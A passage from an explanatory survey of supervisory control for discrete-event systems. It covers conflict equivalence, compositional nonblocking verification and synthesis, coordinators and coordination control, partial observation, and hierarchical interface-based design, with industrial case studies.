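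### When two components are interchangeable

Suppose an engineer wants to replace a component G by a smaller automaton H before building any product. The replacement is safe if it cannot change the answer to the question about blocking, whatever the rest of the system looks like. Malik, Streader and Reeves turned this into a definition. Two automata G and H are conflict equivalent if, for every automaton T,

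G ‖ T is nonblocking if and only if H ‖ T is nonblocking.

T stands for everything else in the system, including parts that nobody has designed yet. The definition comes from testing theory in computer science, which treats two processes as equal if they pass the same tests. Here a test is any automaton that runs beside the component, and the component passes if the combination is nonblocking.

Composition preserves conflict equivalence, so if G and H are equivalent, G ‖ T and H ‖ T are too. An algorithm can therefore replace components one at a time with equivalent ones, without rechecking the whole system. Conflict equivalence is also the coarsest relation with this property that preserves nonblocking. If two automata are not conflict equivalent, then in some system, replacing one with the other changes whether the system is nonblocking.

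The simplified automata are often nondeterministic, meaning that the same event may lead from one state to several others. For these automata, the survey defines nonblocking by states, so that every state the automaton can reach must have a path to a marked state. A definition by strings would be too weak, because one run of a string might be extendable to a completed task while another run with the same events is stuck. It would also be harder to check. Masopust shows that checking by strings is PSPACE-complete even for a single nondeterministic automaton, whereas checking by states needs only the forward and backward searches.

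### Hide, simplify, compose, repeat

Flordal and Malik's *Modular Nonblocking Verification Using Conflict Equivalence* builds an algorithm on this definition. The algorithm first finds local events, which occur in only one automaton, and hides them by relabeling their transitions with the silent event τ, which no other automaton can observe or block. It then simplifies each automaton separately, using rules that preserve conflict equivalence. Next it picks a few automata, usually two, and replaces them with their synchronous product. Events that only those automata shared are now local, so the algorithm can hide them and simplify again. It repeats this until one automaton is left, with only silent events, and checks whether that automaton can block. If an intermediate automaton has no marked states, the algorithm can stop early, because the full system cannot have any either.

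The two users from the previous section, who each need resources A and B and take them in opposite orders, show why the algorithm hides events rather than erasing them. Let one automaton record who holds A and another record who holds B. With the automata for the two users, this makes four. Composing user 1 with the record for A gives an automaton with four states:

- A is free and user 1 is idle.
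- User 1 holds A only.
- User 1 holds both resources.
- User 2 holds A.

Only these two automata contain the event a₁, in which user 1 takes A, so the algorithm hides it, and the transition from the first state to the second becomes silent. Composing user 2 with the record for B gives an automaton of the same shape, in which user 2 takes B silently.

When the algorithm composes the two halves, it finds the deadlock. Once both silent steps have occurred, the half containing user 1 can continue only with b₁, and the half containing user 2 can continue only with a₂. Each of those events needs both halves, so neither can occur. If the engineer had instead used natural projection to erase a₁ and b₂, the states before and after each silent step would have merged. Each half would then appear ready for either b₁ or a₂ whenever both resources are free, and the product would be nonblocking. Projection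 gives the right answer only if it has the observer property, which also matters for coordinators.

These automata are so small that nothing can be simplified, and the final product has the same six states as before. The method helps when many components are loosely connected and composing a few of them makes many events local.

### Rules for merging states

The rule that usually removes most states is older than conflict equivalence. It merges states whose futures have the same structure when silent steps are ignored, a relation called weak bisimulation or observation equivalence. An algorithm can compute this relation in time cubic in the number of states. But weak bisimulation keeps many states separate even though merging them would not change whether the component blocks with any partner, so Flordal and Malik add rules that merge more.

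Two of their rules apply to states that are incoming equivalent. Two states are incoming equivalent if the same events lead to both from exactly the same states, with silent steps allowed before and after each event, and if the automaton can begin in both or in neither. It is then impossible to tell from the automaton's history which of the two states it is in.

The **active events rule** merges incoming equivalent states from which the same events are possible next, again allowing for silent steps. Completing a task counts as an event here, so both states or neither must be able to reach a marked state silently. Suppose a machine receives a part (event a), which is either sound or cracked, and then tests it (b). Testing a sound part leads to a finished state, while testing a cracked part leads to a state where the machine can only discard it (c) before finishing. The model has separate states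 for "sound part received" and "cracked part received," but both follow a and allow only b. The rule merges them into a single state from which b may lead to either result, which postpones the nondeterministic choice by one step. With either the original or the merged model, a partner gets stuck if it blocks b and must handle both results if it allows b.

The condition on the next events is necessary. If a sound part needed b and a cracked part needed c, the merged state would allow both. A partner that permits only b could then always continue from the merged state, but in the real system it would get stuck when the part is cracked.

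The **silent continuation rule** merges incoming equivalent states that can each silently reach a stable state, one with no silent transitions out of it. For example, a vending machine might first offer only coffee, then only tea after a hidden timeout, and then only a refund after another. Each choice completes the transaction. The coffee and tea states allow different next events, so the active events rule does not apply. But the machine starts in the coffee state and can pass silently to the tea state, so the two are incoming equivalent if nothing else leads to them. Both can silently reach the refund state, which is stable.

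The rule merges the coffee and tea states into one that offers both drinks and can still time out. A partner must be able to accept a refund, because both timeouts may occur before it acts. Each model, original or merged, blocks before a drink is chosen exactly when the partner cannot accept a refund. The order in which the machine withdraws the drinks does not affect blocking.

The **certain conflicts rule** removes behaviour that leads to conflict whatever the partner does afterwards. Suppose event a leads to state 1, where b is the only possible event, and b leads either to a finished state or to a dead end. If a partner forbids b after a, the automaton is stuck in state 1, and if the partner allows b, the automaton can reach the dead end. Every partner that allows a therefore conflicts with this automaton, so the rule replaces state 1 and everything after it with a single dead end. This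 can remove a large part of an automaton, because the details of what happens after conflict becomes certain no longer matter.

Finding all certain conflicts can take exponential time and produce an automaton larger than the original. Malik and colleagues report that an implementation of the full method did not make verification faster. Practical programs use versions that need less computation. For example, they treat a state as dead if it can silently reach a dead end, and they drop an event's other outcomes from a state if the event can also lead from that state to a dead end.

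The rules do not yield the smallest automaton, and there may not be a unique smallest one. Flordal and Malik show three different six-state automata that are all conflict equivalent and cannot be made smaller. Researchers have since found a standard form that is the same for all conflict equivalent automata, but computing it has exponential complexity, and according to the survey nobody has used it for compositional verification.

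Any order of composition gives the correct answer, but the order affects speed and memory. By default, Flordal and Malik's program takes the automaton with the fewest transitions, considers each pair that contains it, and chooses the pair with the highest proportion of events that would become local. Other settings start from the automaton with the most states, or gather all automata that use a given event.

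### How well it works

Flordal and Malik tested the program on a desktop computer with 512 megabytes of memory. Their models came from manufacturing, car electronics and a toy railway, along with artificial systems that can be made as large as one likes. The largest intermediate automaton shows how much of the system the program had to hold at once:

| Model | Automata | States in full product | States in largest intermediate automaton | Time | Result |
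|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW central locking | 65 | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1,897 | 5.0 s | nonblocking |
| BMW central locking, faulty variant | 64 | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 11 | 0.13 s | blocking |
| Production cell for mounting frames | 67 | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 810 | 5.4 s | nonblocking |
| Large manufacturing system (AIP) | 117 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1,050 | 6.2 s | nonblocking |
| Toy railway | 84 | 13,680 | 1,800 | 12 s | blocking |
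| 1,024 dining philosophers | 2,048 | 8.5 × 10⁶⁷⁴ | 35 | 41 s | blocking |
| Transfer line with 512 cells | 2,560 | 5.8 × 10⁹²⁴ | 24 | 3.3 min | nonblocking |

The philosophers result contrasts sharply with the synthesis experiment by Moor and colleagues, which exceeded a gigabyte of memory at fourteen philosophers. But Moor and colleagues computed a supervisor that prevents deadlock, while Flordal and Malik only established that a deadlock exists. The artificial models are also easier to check than one would expect from their state counts, because each consists of many copies of one small problem. The program does not look for this symmetry, but simplification keeps the intermediate automata equally small however many copies there are.

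The industrial models are better evidence, since their components differ. Most took a few seconds. The slowest was the toy railway, even though its full product has only 13,680 states, by far the fewest in the table, and listing them directly would have been easy. The number of states in the product is therefore a poor guide to how hard a model is for this method.

Flordal and Malik report that time and memory grow linearly with the number of subsystems in the artificial models, but their times for the transfer line grow faster than that. The time rose from 5.7 seconds for 128 cells to 29 seconds for 256 and 3.3 minutes for 512, so each doubling multiplied it by five or more. Growth was closer to linear for the philosophers, at about two and a half times per doubling, but only after Flordal and Malik changed the default order of composition, which had performed badly. They list no failed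 runs and give no times for other methods on the same models, so the table shows what the method can do on chosen examples but not how often it fails.

Flordal and Malik's journal version of this work, *Compositional Verification in Supervisory Control*, extends the method to controllability by translating it into blocking. The survey describes one such translation, which adds a dead-end state to each requirement automaton and makes every uncontrollable event that the requirement forbids lead there. If the plant can generate one of these events, the system can reach the dead end and block. One program can then check both controllability and nonblocking.

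An engineer who learns that a system blocks also needs to know how. The final automaton contains little except silent events, so a path through it is almost useless as an explanation. Malik and colleagues describe how a program can work back through the simplifications one at a time, restoring the missing events until it has a string of the original system that leads to a blocked state. For most rules, each step involves only the component that the rule simplified. For certain conflicts, the program may also have to examine the rest of the system, which can take a lot of computation.

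### From checking to synthesis

Conflict equivalence is used to check whether existing supervisors work together. If they don't, someone still has to find a supervisor that works. Malik and Flordal (2008) therefore proposed a compositional algorithm for synthesis in *Compositional Synthesis of Discrete Event Systems via Synthesis Equivalence*. Such algorithms rely on synthesis equivalence. The survey defines two automata as synthesis equivalent if combining either one with any third automaton leads to the same maximally permissive controlled behaviour.

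Simplification is harder here than in verification because a supervisor must specify which events to disable. If the algorithm hides a controllable event, it may discard a distinction that the supervisor needs. One solution described in the survey is to keep a simplified model of the remaining problem in one collection of automata and the parts of the supervisor found so far in another. Before the algorithm discards information about a component, it saves any control decisions that depend on it. At the end, the first collection is empty, and the automata in the second together exert the same control as a single supervisor for the whole system.

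Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian report in *A Framework for Compositional Synthesis of Modular Nonblocking Supervisors* that this approach computed supervisors for systems with more than 10¹⁴ reachable states in less than 30 seconds. They say it works best for models with many small automata. The resulting supervisors need no separate test for conflict, because the algorithm already accounts for the interactions. However, the parts of the supervisor may no longer correspond to individual requirements, which makes it less readable than the small hand-designed automata in the three-machine factory.

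### Designs that rule out conflict

The structure of some systems guarantees that no conflict can occur. The simplest case is a set of nonblocking automata that share no events, since none can stop another from finishing. Malik and colleagues point out that complete separation is rare in practice, because requirements exist to connect components that would otherwise be independent.

Goorden and colleagues found conditions that allow such connections and suit the way infrastructure engineers model sensors and actuators. If a model satisfies the following conditions, which they call CNMS (Controllable and Nonblocking Modular Supervisors), no synthesis is needed:

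- The plant components share no events. Each has at least one marked state, and every state of a component can be reached from every other state.
- Every requirement has the form "event μ needs condition C," where μ is controllable, and no event has more than one requirement.
- C lists alternative combinations of component states. No combination refers to the same component twice, and C never negates the only state of a component that has just one.
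- C refers only to sensors, meaning components whose events are all uncontrollable.

Under these conditions, the requirements themselves act as a supervisor that is controllable, nonblocking and maximally permissive. It is controllable because no requirement restricts an uncontrollable event. It is nonblocking because no requirement restricts the sensors, and each sensor can reach any of its states without affecting any other component. If a requirement forbids an actuator's next move toward a marked state, some sequence of sensor events can therefore make the requirement's condition true, and the actuator can then move. Repeating this brings every actuator to a marked state, after which the sensors can return to their own marked states.

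The argument depends on the model treating sensors as independent of actuators. In a real installation, the sensor for "barrier closed" changes only if the motor moves the barrier. Goorden and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a supervisor proven deadlock-free in a model without such interactions may deadlock on the physical system. If the engineer adds the interaction by letting the sensor and motor share events, the two have to become a single component, which is no longer a pure sensor. Requirements that refer to that component violate the last condition, as do requirements about timers or about two actuators that must not run at the same time.

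Goorden and colleagues therefore also consider models that satisfy every condition except the one about sensors. For these, they draw a dependency graph with one node for each component. If a requirement restricts an event of component P according to the state of component Q, the graph has an arrow from P to Q. Drawing the graph does not require building the product.

If the graph has no cycles and no component depends on itself, synthesis is again unnecessary. A component with no outgoing arrows is unrestricted, so it can always reach all its states. A component that depends only on such components can wait until they satisfy its conditions, so it can also reach all its states. Repeating this argument covers the whole graph.

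In the example of two users with resources A and B, the graph has a cycle because the condition for each user to take a resource refers to the other user. When they take the resources in opposite orders, this mutual dependence produces the deadlock. When both take A first, the graph is the same but there is no deadlock. A cycle therefore means that synthesis may be needed, but the graph alone is not enough to determine whether it is.

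Even then, synthesis can often leave out part of the system. Goorden and colleagues identify each group of components that depend on one another in a cycle and add every component that depends on the group, directly or indirectly. Enlarged groups that share a component have to be merged, because otherwise one supervisor might disable the only exit that the other leaves open, as happened with the two repair requirements. Each resulting group needs its own supervisor, while components outside all the groups need only the original requirements. The supervisors are jointly nonblocking and maximally permissive, so no conflict test is needed.

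Goorden and colleagues first tried this on a production line built for vocational training. It has six workstations with 28 actuators and 59 sensors, modelled as 75 components with 214 requirements. One station satisfied all the conditions, and another had a dependency graph without cycles, so neither would need synthesis on its own. The full line contained five separate cycles. A single synthesis for the whole line, which has 5.9 × 10²⁶ uncontrolled states, took 370 seconds. The five reduced problems had between 4 and 512 states and took less than a second each. None of the five supervisors disabled anything beyond what the requirements already forbade, but Goorden and colleagues could establish this only by computing them.

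The larger case was the Eerste Heinenoord Tunnel, a road tunnel south of Rotterdam. Its model has 492 components, 1,668 requirements and about 1.87 × 10²²⁶ uncontrolled states. The merging step put all the cycles into one large group, but that group contained only 157 of the components and 1,312 of the requirements. Synthesis for the group took 19.4 seconds.

Methods that did not use the dependency graph in this way did poorly on the full tunnel model. Compositional synthesis ran out of memory with four gigabytes available. Multilevel synthesis produced a set of supervisors in about 220 seconds, but did not check them for conflict. When Goorden and colleagues tried that check, both a compositional program and one based on binary decision diagrams ran out of memory. Compositional methods can therefore fail on real infrastructure, even though they handled artificial systems with far more states.

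The dependency graph helps only if the model fits the required format and the graph's cycles involve a limited part of the system. Goorden and colleagues report that the locks, bridges and tunnels they studied with the Dutch infrastructure agency all fit. They say the movement of wafers through a lithography machine is hard to express this way. In the worst case, every component belongs to one group, and the engineer has to solve the original problem.

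## Coordinators that restore progress and global requirements

A coordinator is an additional supervisor that runs beside the local ones. Engineers use coordinators to remove conflict when each local supervisor is correct but the supervisors can block one another. Coordinators also help enforce requirements that span several components and that no local supervisor can enforce alone.

### Removing a conflict

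When two users take resources A and B in opposite orders, the supervisors for the two resources leave six reachable states, one of which is a deadlock. A coordinator can remove the deadlock by disabling b₂ after a₁ and a₁ after b₂, so that neither user starts while the other holds a resource. In programming terms, it is a lock that a user must take before taking either resource. It needs only two states, "free" and "occupied". The events a₁ and b₂ move it from free to occupied, where it disables both of them, and r₁ or r₂ moves it back. The other five states remain reachable, as they would under a single supervisor for both requirements, so the coordinator is no more restrictive than that supervisor.

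A coordinator can only disable events, so it cannot usefully resolve every conflict. For the two repair requirements, the only coordinator that prevents blocking never lets the machine start. The engineer has to change a requirement to get a machine that runs.

### Computing a coordinator from a smaller model

In *Supervisory Control Architecture for Discrete-Event Systems* (2008), Lei Feng and Wonham compute coordinators from abstractions to avoid building the joint behaviour of a large system. The engineer erases most events from each locally supervised part by natural projection, composes the resulting models and synthesizes a coordinator for the composition. On the real system, the coordinator follows only the events that the projection kept.

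The projection P must keep every event that two parts share, and it must have the observer property for each part. If L is the marked language of a part, P is an L-observer when the following holds for every prefix s of a string in L and every t in P(L) that begins with P(s):

there is a string u such that su ∈ L and P(su) = t.

So if the abstract model contains a way to complete a task, the real part can complete the task that way from whatever state it is in.

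Under these two conditions, a coordinator that is nonblocking on the abstract model is also nonblocking on the real system. Suppose the real system has generated the string s. On the abstract model, P(s) extends to a string t that completes a task for every part. By the observer property, each part can continue its own share of s to a completed task that agrees with t. Since t contains all the shared events, the parts' continuations have those events in the same order, so the continuations can be interleaved into a single continuation of s.

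In the two-resource example, erasing a₂ already violates the observer property. Under the supervisor for A, user 1 can take A after b₂ but not after b₂a₂, because user 2 then has A. These two strings look the same once a₂ is erased. Erasing a₂ from the completed task b₂a₁b₁r₁a₂r₂ gives b₂a₁b₁r₁r₂, but no continuation of b₂a₂ gives that string when a₂ is erased.

The observer property is sufficient but not necessary. If the engineer erases a₂ and b₁ from the six-state system, the abstract model still has a dead end after a₁b₂, and synthesis produces the correct coordinator. Erasing a₁ and b₂ instead hides the deadlock, as it did in the conflict check. Without the observer property, the engineer must examine the full system to tell whether the abstraction has hidden a deadlock.

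For an automaton with n states, checking the observer property takes time of order n², and adding events to the projection until the property holds takes time of order n³ (Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen, 2012, *On Algorithms and Extensions of Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems*). Each state of a projected automaton stands for a set of states that the original might be in, so a projection can have exponentially more states than the original. A projection with the observer property never has more states than the original, so adding events to a projection can reduce its number of states.

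For the coordinator to be maximally permissive as well, the abstraction must represent controllability correctly. Suppose the projection erases the start event α of the three-state machine and keeps the breakdown λ. In the abstract model, λ is possible from the beginning and cannot be prevented, although the real machine can stay off. Synthesis would then find no coordinator that prevents breakdowns. A condition called local control consistency rules out this problem. It requires that if an uncontrollable event is possible next in the abstract model, and the real part can reach that event through erased events, then the part can reach it through erased events that are all uncontrollable.

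*Model Abstraction of Nondeterministic Finite-State Automata in Supervisor Synthesis* (2010), by Rong Su, Jan van Schuppen and Jacobus Rooda, abstracts the automaton instead of its language and allows the result to be nondeterministic. The abstract model can therefore preserve the fact that the same observed string may lead either to a state from which the system can finish or to one from which it cannot. Projecting the language loses this distinction.

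### Dividing a requirement that spans components

Local modular control does not reduce computation when a requirement affects every component, because the local plant is then the whole plant. Coordination control, which Jan Komenda and van Schuppen proposed in 2008, handles this case by dividing the requirement.

Suppose two components share no events, and the requirement is that x₁ in component 1 must happen before x₂ in component 2, so K = {x₁x₂}. Projecting K onto each component gives {x₁} and {x₂}, and running these in parallel also allows x₂x₁. But if the supervisor for component 2 can also observe x₁, the projection of K onto its events is {x₁x₂}, and the parallel composition equals K.

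In general, the engineer chooses a set Σₖ of events for the coordinator, which must include all shared events. With Pᵢ₊ₖ for the projection that keeps the events of component i and those in Σₖ, K is conditionally decomposable if

K = P₁₊ₖ(K) ‖ P₂₊ₖ(K).

The set of all events always works as Σₖ, so the aim is to find a small set that works. *Supervisory Control of Modular Discrete-Event Systems under Partial Observation* (Komenda and Masopust, 2023) gives the example of two trains whose tracks merge at a bridge. Each train has four events: it waits, has its arrival signal accepted, enters the bridge and leaves it. The trains must not be on the bridge together or wait forever. To divide this requirement between the trains' supervisors, Σₖ needs only the two waiting events, so neither supervisor has to track when the other train enters or leaves.

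A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a given Σₖ works and add events until one does, but it does not guarantee the smallest such set. *Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems Revisited* (Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen, 2013) proves that finding the smallest set is NP-hard by a reduction from minimum set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element.

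In this construction, each element bᵢ contributes two strings to K. The first is aᵢabᵢ, and the second is aᵢ followed by all the sets that contain bᵢ and then a. Component 1 has the events for elements, component 2 has the events for sets, and both have a and the aᵢ. If Σₖ contains neither bᵢ nor any set that contains bᵢ, the supervisor for component 1 may follow the first string while the supervisor for component 2 follows the second, which produces a string outside K. Σₖ must therefore include, for every element, either the element itself or a set that contains it. Replacing an element with such a set never makes Σₖ larger, so a smallest Σₖ gives a smallest cover.

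Once Σₖ is fixed, the coordinator's model is Gₖ = Pₖ(G₁) ‖ Pₖ(G₂), where Pₖ keeps only the events in Σₖ. At this stage Gₖ does not restrict the plant, because the projection of every plant string onto Σₖ is already a string of Gₖ. It gives each local supervisor a model of the other component, limited to the events in Σₖ. The engineer then synthesizes the supervisor for component i on the plant Gᵢ ‖ Gₖ, with Pᵢ₊ₖ(K) as its requirement.

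### What local supervisors can achieve together

Two local supervisors can achieve exactly K only if each can achieve its own share. In *A Relaxed Framework for Coordination Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Komenda, Masopust and van Schuppen (2015) call K conditionally controllable if each component's share, Pᵢ₊ₖ(K), is controllable with respect to L(Gᵢ ‖ Gₖ). Suppose K and its prefix closure are conditionally decomposable. Then nonblocking local supervisors can each stay within their share and together produce exactly K if and only if K is conditionally controllable and each share satisfies the marking equation for its own plant. The proof applies the basic existence theorem to each component and uses decomposability to recombine the shares.

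Conditional controllability is stricter than ordinary controllability. The 2012 paper shows this with a small system that can be pictured as two valves in series. Component 1 opens valve 1 (event a), component 2 opens valve 2 (b), and liquid flows (u) only once both are open. A supervisor can disable a and b but not u, which the components share. A specification that allows valve 1 to open and nothing else is controllable, because a supervisor can keep valve 2 shut. With Σₖ = {u}, it is not conditionally controllable, because the model for valve 1's supervisor doesn't contain b, so u can follow a at any moment in that model.

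Suppose now that liquid must never flow. A single supervisor would let either valve open, but not both. What the local supervisors allow depends on Σₖ:

| Events in Σₖ | Behaviour under the local supervisors |
|---|---|
| u | both valves stay shut |
| b and u | valve 1 may open, valve 2 stays shut |
| a, b and u | either valve may open, but not both |

All three choices are safe, and the requirement is conditionally decomposable under each. With b in Σₖ, the supervisor for valve 1 can detect that valve 2 is shut, so it can let valve 1 open. The supervisor for valve 2 still cannot observe a, so it has to keep valve 2 shut. The local supervisors match the single supervisor only when Σₖ contains every system event.

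If the projections have the observer property and local control consistency, every controllable language is conditionally controllable. In the valve system, local control consistency fails because the projection erases b, a controllable event that has to occur before u can follow a.

### Why a supervised coordinator does not help

The 2012 version of the framework also had a supervisor Sₖ for the coordinator's model Gₖ, and the plants for the local supervisors contained the supervised model Sₖ/Gₖ instead of Gₖ. The idea came from the fact that supremal controllable sublanguages are antimonotone in the plant, so if the requirement stays the same and the plant gets smaller, K↑ stays the same or gets larger. A smaller plant has fewer uncontrollable events that could break the requirement. For example, no supervisor can guarantee that the three-state machine never breaks down, but a machine without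 the event λ would satisfy that requirement with no supervisor. Replacing Gₖ with the smaller Sₖ/Gₖ should therefore make the local supervisors more permissive.

Komenda and colleagues found that a language M within Gᵢ ‖ (Sₖ/Gₖ) is controllable with respect to that smaller plant exactly when it is controllable with respect to Gᵢ ‖ Gₖ. Controllability with respect to the larger plant implies controllability with respect to the smaller one, because the smaller plant has no additional uncontrollable continuations. For the converse, suppose the larger plant can follow a prefix of M with an uncontrollable event. Sₖ cannot disable that event, so the smaller plant can generate it too, and M must allow it. Antimonotonicity helps only when the smaller plant lacks some uncontrollable event, and a supervisor never removes one directly.

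The 2015 framework therefore leaves Sₖ out of the local plants and adds a supervisor for the coordinator only at the end, if at all. Let C₁ and C₂ be the languages of the two local supervisors, assumed to be nonconflicting. If Pₖ(C₁) ∩ Pₖ(C₂) is controllable with respect to Gₖ, then C₁ ‖ C₂ is the largest conditionally controllable sublanguage of K. This condition is weaker than requiring both the observer property and a stricter version of local control consistency. In a worked example with six events, those two requirements put four events in Σₖ, while the weaker condition gives the same result with three.

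If the test fails, the engineer computes the largest controllable sublanguage of Pₖ(C₁) ∩ Pₖ(C₂) and runs a supervisor for it alongside the other two. For closed requirements, this always produces a conditionally controllable sublanguage of K. The engineer can also compute the sublanguages separately for Pₖ(C₁) and Pₖ(C₂), without building the intersection.

The result may be empty, so "always" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. In the valve system with Σₖ = {u}, both local supervisors keep their valves shut, so the intersection contains only the empty string. But Gₖ omits the events a and b, so u is possible in Gₖ from the start. No nonempty language without u is therefore controllable with respect to Gₖ, and the last step returns the empty language, even though the two local supervisors already prevent the flow.

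An engineer who only needs a safe system can use C₁ and C₂ without the extra supervisor from that last step, because C₁ ‖ C₂ lies within K by conditional decomposability and neither local supervisor disables an uncontrollable event. The extra supervisor makes the result conditionally controllable, so that each local supervisor, run on its own model, does nothing outside its share of the joint behaviour.

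When requirements are not closed, C₁ and C₂ may also conflict. Komenda and colleagues handle this with a coordinator of the kind Feng and Wonham compute. The full procedure is to choose Σₖ, divide the requirement, synthesize the local supervisors and, if they conflict, add a coordinator that makes their combination nonblocking.

### When supervisors miss some events

So far, the local supervisors have observed every event in their own models. Real sensors miss events, and a supervisor has to make the same decision after any two strings that look the same to it. A language that never calls for different decisions in such a case is called observable. Observable languages are not closed under union, so a requirement may have no largest observable sublanguage. Researchers therefore often use a stronger property, normality. With P for the projection that erases unobservable events, K is normal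 if

K̄ = P⁻¹[P(K̄)] ∩ L(G).

Here P⁻¹ gives all strings that produce a given observation. The equation means that if the plant can generate two strings that produce the same observation, K̄ contains both or neither. In particular, the supervisor never disables an unobservable event. Normal languages are closed under union, so a largest normal sublanguage always exists. If all controllable events are observable, a controllable language is normal exactly when it is observable.

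Komenda and Masopust show that computing the largest normal sublanguage module by module always gives a normal result if the local results are nonconflicting, but the combined result may be too strict. For example, suppose a tank can leak (u) only after a pump starts (c). The pump and tank modules share u, and the overall observer can detect c but not u. If the tank must never leak, a supervisor for the whole system can ensure this by never starting the pump. But the tank's own supervisor observes nothing, and in the tank's model a leak is possible from the start, so the largest normal sublanguage of the tank's requirement is empty.

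Modified observation consistency excludes such cases. Suppose the system has generated s, and a module could have generated a string t that looks the same, on the module's own observations, as its part of s. Then the system must be able to generate a string that looks like s to the overall observer and whose part in that module is t. The tank fails this condition. When no events are observed, the tank's own observations are consistent with a leak, but the overall observer can rule one out because it would have detected the pump starting.

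The combination of the local results is the largest normal sublanguage of the whole requirement if the system is consistent in this sense, every module can reach all the behaviour in its own model, and the local results are nonconflicting. Komenda and Masopust also prove that consistency holds whenever all shared events are observable. For a requirement that spans components, all events in Σₖ must be observable. Guaranteeing the largest language that is both controllable and normal also requires either that the events in Σₖ be controllable or that the projections have the observer property and local control consistency.

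### The patient table of an MRI scanner

Komenda and Masopust tested these results on Rolf Theunissen's model of the patient table in an MRI scanner. They treated it as four modules: VAxis and HAxis for the vertical and horizontal axes, HVN, and UI, the user interface. The requirement also has four parts, but they do not match the modules one to one.

Two of the parts each concern a single module, so no coordination is necessary:

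| | Requirement | Module | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vertical axis** | 12 states, 44 transitions | 15 states, 50 transitions | 15 states, 36 transitions |
| **Horizontal axis** | 112 states, 736 transitions | 128 states, 1,002 transitions | 80 states, 320 transitions |

A third part, HVReq, has only ten events, but it concerns both axes and HVN. Komenda and Masopust needed a Σₖ with 14 events to divide it among the three modules. The resulting coordinator has 160 states and 1,287 transitions, and each module gets a local supervisor. The coordinator is larger than either axis and more than ten times the size of the vertical one. It is still small by the standards of this field, and they did the computations on a laptop.

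The case study shows that the method can be carried out on an industrial model, but it is a weak test of partial observation. Theunissen's model assumed that the supervisor observes every event, and Komenda and Masopust chose which ones to hide. They kept the events in the requirements observable, hid the others, and then made the coordinator's events observable where the theorem required it. With 14 events in Σₖ and ten in the requirement, HVReq needed 16 observable events. In a real design, each additional observable event might require another sensor.

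### Testing for observation consistency

The coordinator's events were made observable because there was no known way to test for modified observation consistency directly. In 2023, researchers knew that this problem was PSPACE-hard, but not whether any algorithm could solve it. Miao, Komenda and colleagues proved in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2026) that none can. The same is true of plain observation consistency, which requires only that any two abstract strings with the same observable events have some realizations in the full system that produce the same observations.

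The proof represents each run of the plant as a pair of strings, one containing the observable events and the other the events that the abstraction keeps. A set of string pairs that a finite automaton can generate is called a rational relation, and no algorithm can decide whether a given rational relation contains every possible pair. Miao and colleagues build a plant that can generate every string over four events, two for each string in the pair, plus a fifth event that may occur only at the end of certain strings. Runs without the fifth event produce every possible pair, while runs that end with it produce the pairs in the given relation. The plant therefore satisfies modified observation consistency exactly when the relation contains every pair. They report that the AI systems Claude and Codex independently suggested using rational relations.

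The problem is undecidable because the two tapes can get arbitrarily far out of step. If every cycle in the plant contains an event that appears on both tapes, the gap between them is bounded, and testing either form of consistency becomes PSPACE-complete. This condition is restrictive for modular systems. For a module, the events on both tapes are its own observable events, so every cycle in the plant must include one of them. Two independent machines violate this because each can cycle without the other. They still satisfy modified observation consistency, since they share no events. The test also requires an automaton for the whole plant, which modular synthesis is meant to avoid building.

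Local observation consistency, a related condition that is easier to check, plays the role under partial observation that the observer property plays when the supervisor observes everything. It requires that if two strings look the same and the abstraction allows the same controllable event after both, the real system can reach that event after each string through erased events that also look the same. *Complexity of Local Observation Consistency in Discrete-Event Systems* (Masopust, 2026) shows that checking this takes polynomial time for deterministic plants, correcting an earlier published claim that determinism does not make it easier. In a deterministic plant with n states, each string leads to a single state, so there are at most n² pairs to examine. In a nondeterministic plant, a string leads to a set of states, the number of pairs of sets is exponential, and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

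Local observation consistency accompanies a global condition such as observation consistency, so it does not replace the undecidable condition. In practice, a designer who wants a guarantee for modules with partial observation will usually have to make the modules' shared events observable.

### When the coordinator approaches the whole system

Each condition in this section can only add events to the coordinator's event set Σₖ, which starts with every event that at least two components share. Conditional decomposability, the observer property and local control consistency may each require more. If Σₖ grows to include every event, each local plant is the whole plant, and the engineer has to solve the original problem once for every component. Komenda and colleagues expect a single central coordinator to grow too large in some systems as the number of components increases.

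The computation can also grow while the coordinator stays small. One example is the production line of ten machines with a buffer between each pair of neighbours, when the nine buffer rules are treated as one requirement. Sharing the nine events in which a machine delivers a part to a buffer is enough to divide this requirement among the machines. Each of the first nine machines, projected onto its delivery event, becomes a single state in which it can always deliver another part, so the coordinator's model has only one state. But each machine's share of the requirement still contains all nine delivery events, and its states must record which deliveries are possible along the entire line. Local modular control, which kept the buffer rules separate, needed at most 36 pairs of states for each rule.

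A requirement that consists of several smaller ones should therefore be kept as separate requirements, each with a coordinator for only the components it concerns. Komenda and Masopust did this with the patient table. For large systems, Komenda and colleagues likewise suggest arranging the components in groups, giving each group its own coordinator, and using higher-level coordinators between groups.

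## Fixed interfaces and levels between modules

A coordinator repairs the interaction between existing supervisors. Engineers can instead restrict the interaction in advance, so that modules built separately cannot block one another. In *Hierarchical Interface-Based Supervisory Control*, Leduc, Brandin and colleagues (2005) took this idea from circuit design and software engineering, where designers use a component only through its interface. In the simplest version of their method, a high-level subsystem sends requests to a low-level subsystem, which does the work and sends back an answer. The engineer checks each subsystem separately, together with the interface. If both pass, the whole system is controllable and nonblocking, and the engineer can establish this without building the product of the two subsystems.

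### A cell that polishes parts

The method divides the events into four sets that do not overlap: high-level events, low-level events, requests (R) and answers (A). The two subsystems share only requests and answers, so neither can observe or disable the other's internal events. The interface I is an automaton over R and A that runs in parallel with both subsystems. It has to be a command-pair interface, which Song (2006), in *Symbolic Synthesis and Verification of Hierarchical Interface-based Supervisory Control*, defines by two conditions. Every string in L(I) must be a beginning of a string in (RA)∗, and

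Lₘ(I) = (RA)∗ ∩ L(I).

Requests and answers therefore alternate, starting with a request, and the interface is in a marked state exactly when every request has been answered.

Malik and Leduc's *Hierarchical Modelling of Manufacturing Systems Using Discrete Event Systems* describes a cell that polishes parts. Its interface has two states, idle and busy. The request "start" leads from idle to busy, and the answers "complete" and "error" lead back. Inside the cell, a supervisor allows only one sequence of low-level events: dip the part in acid, polish it, dip it again, polish it again, and release it. One of the two answers then follows. With its supervisor, the cell has seven states.

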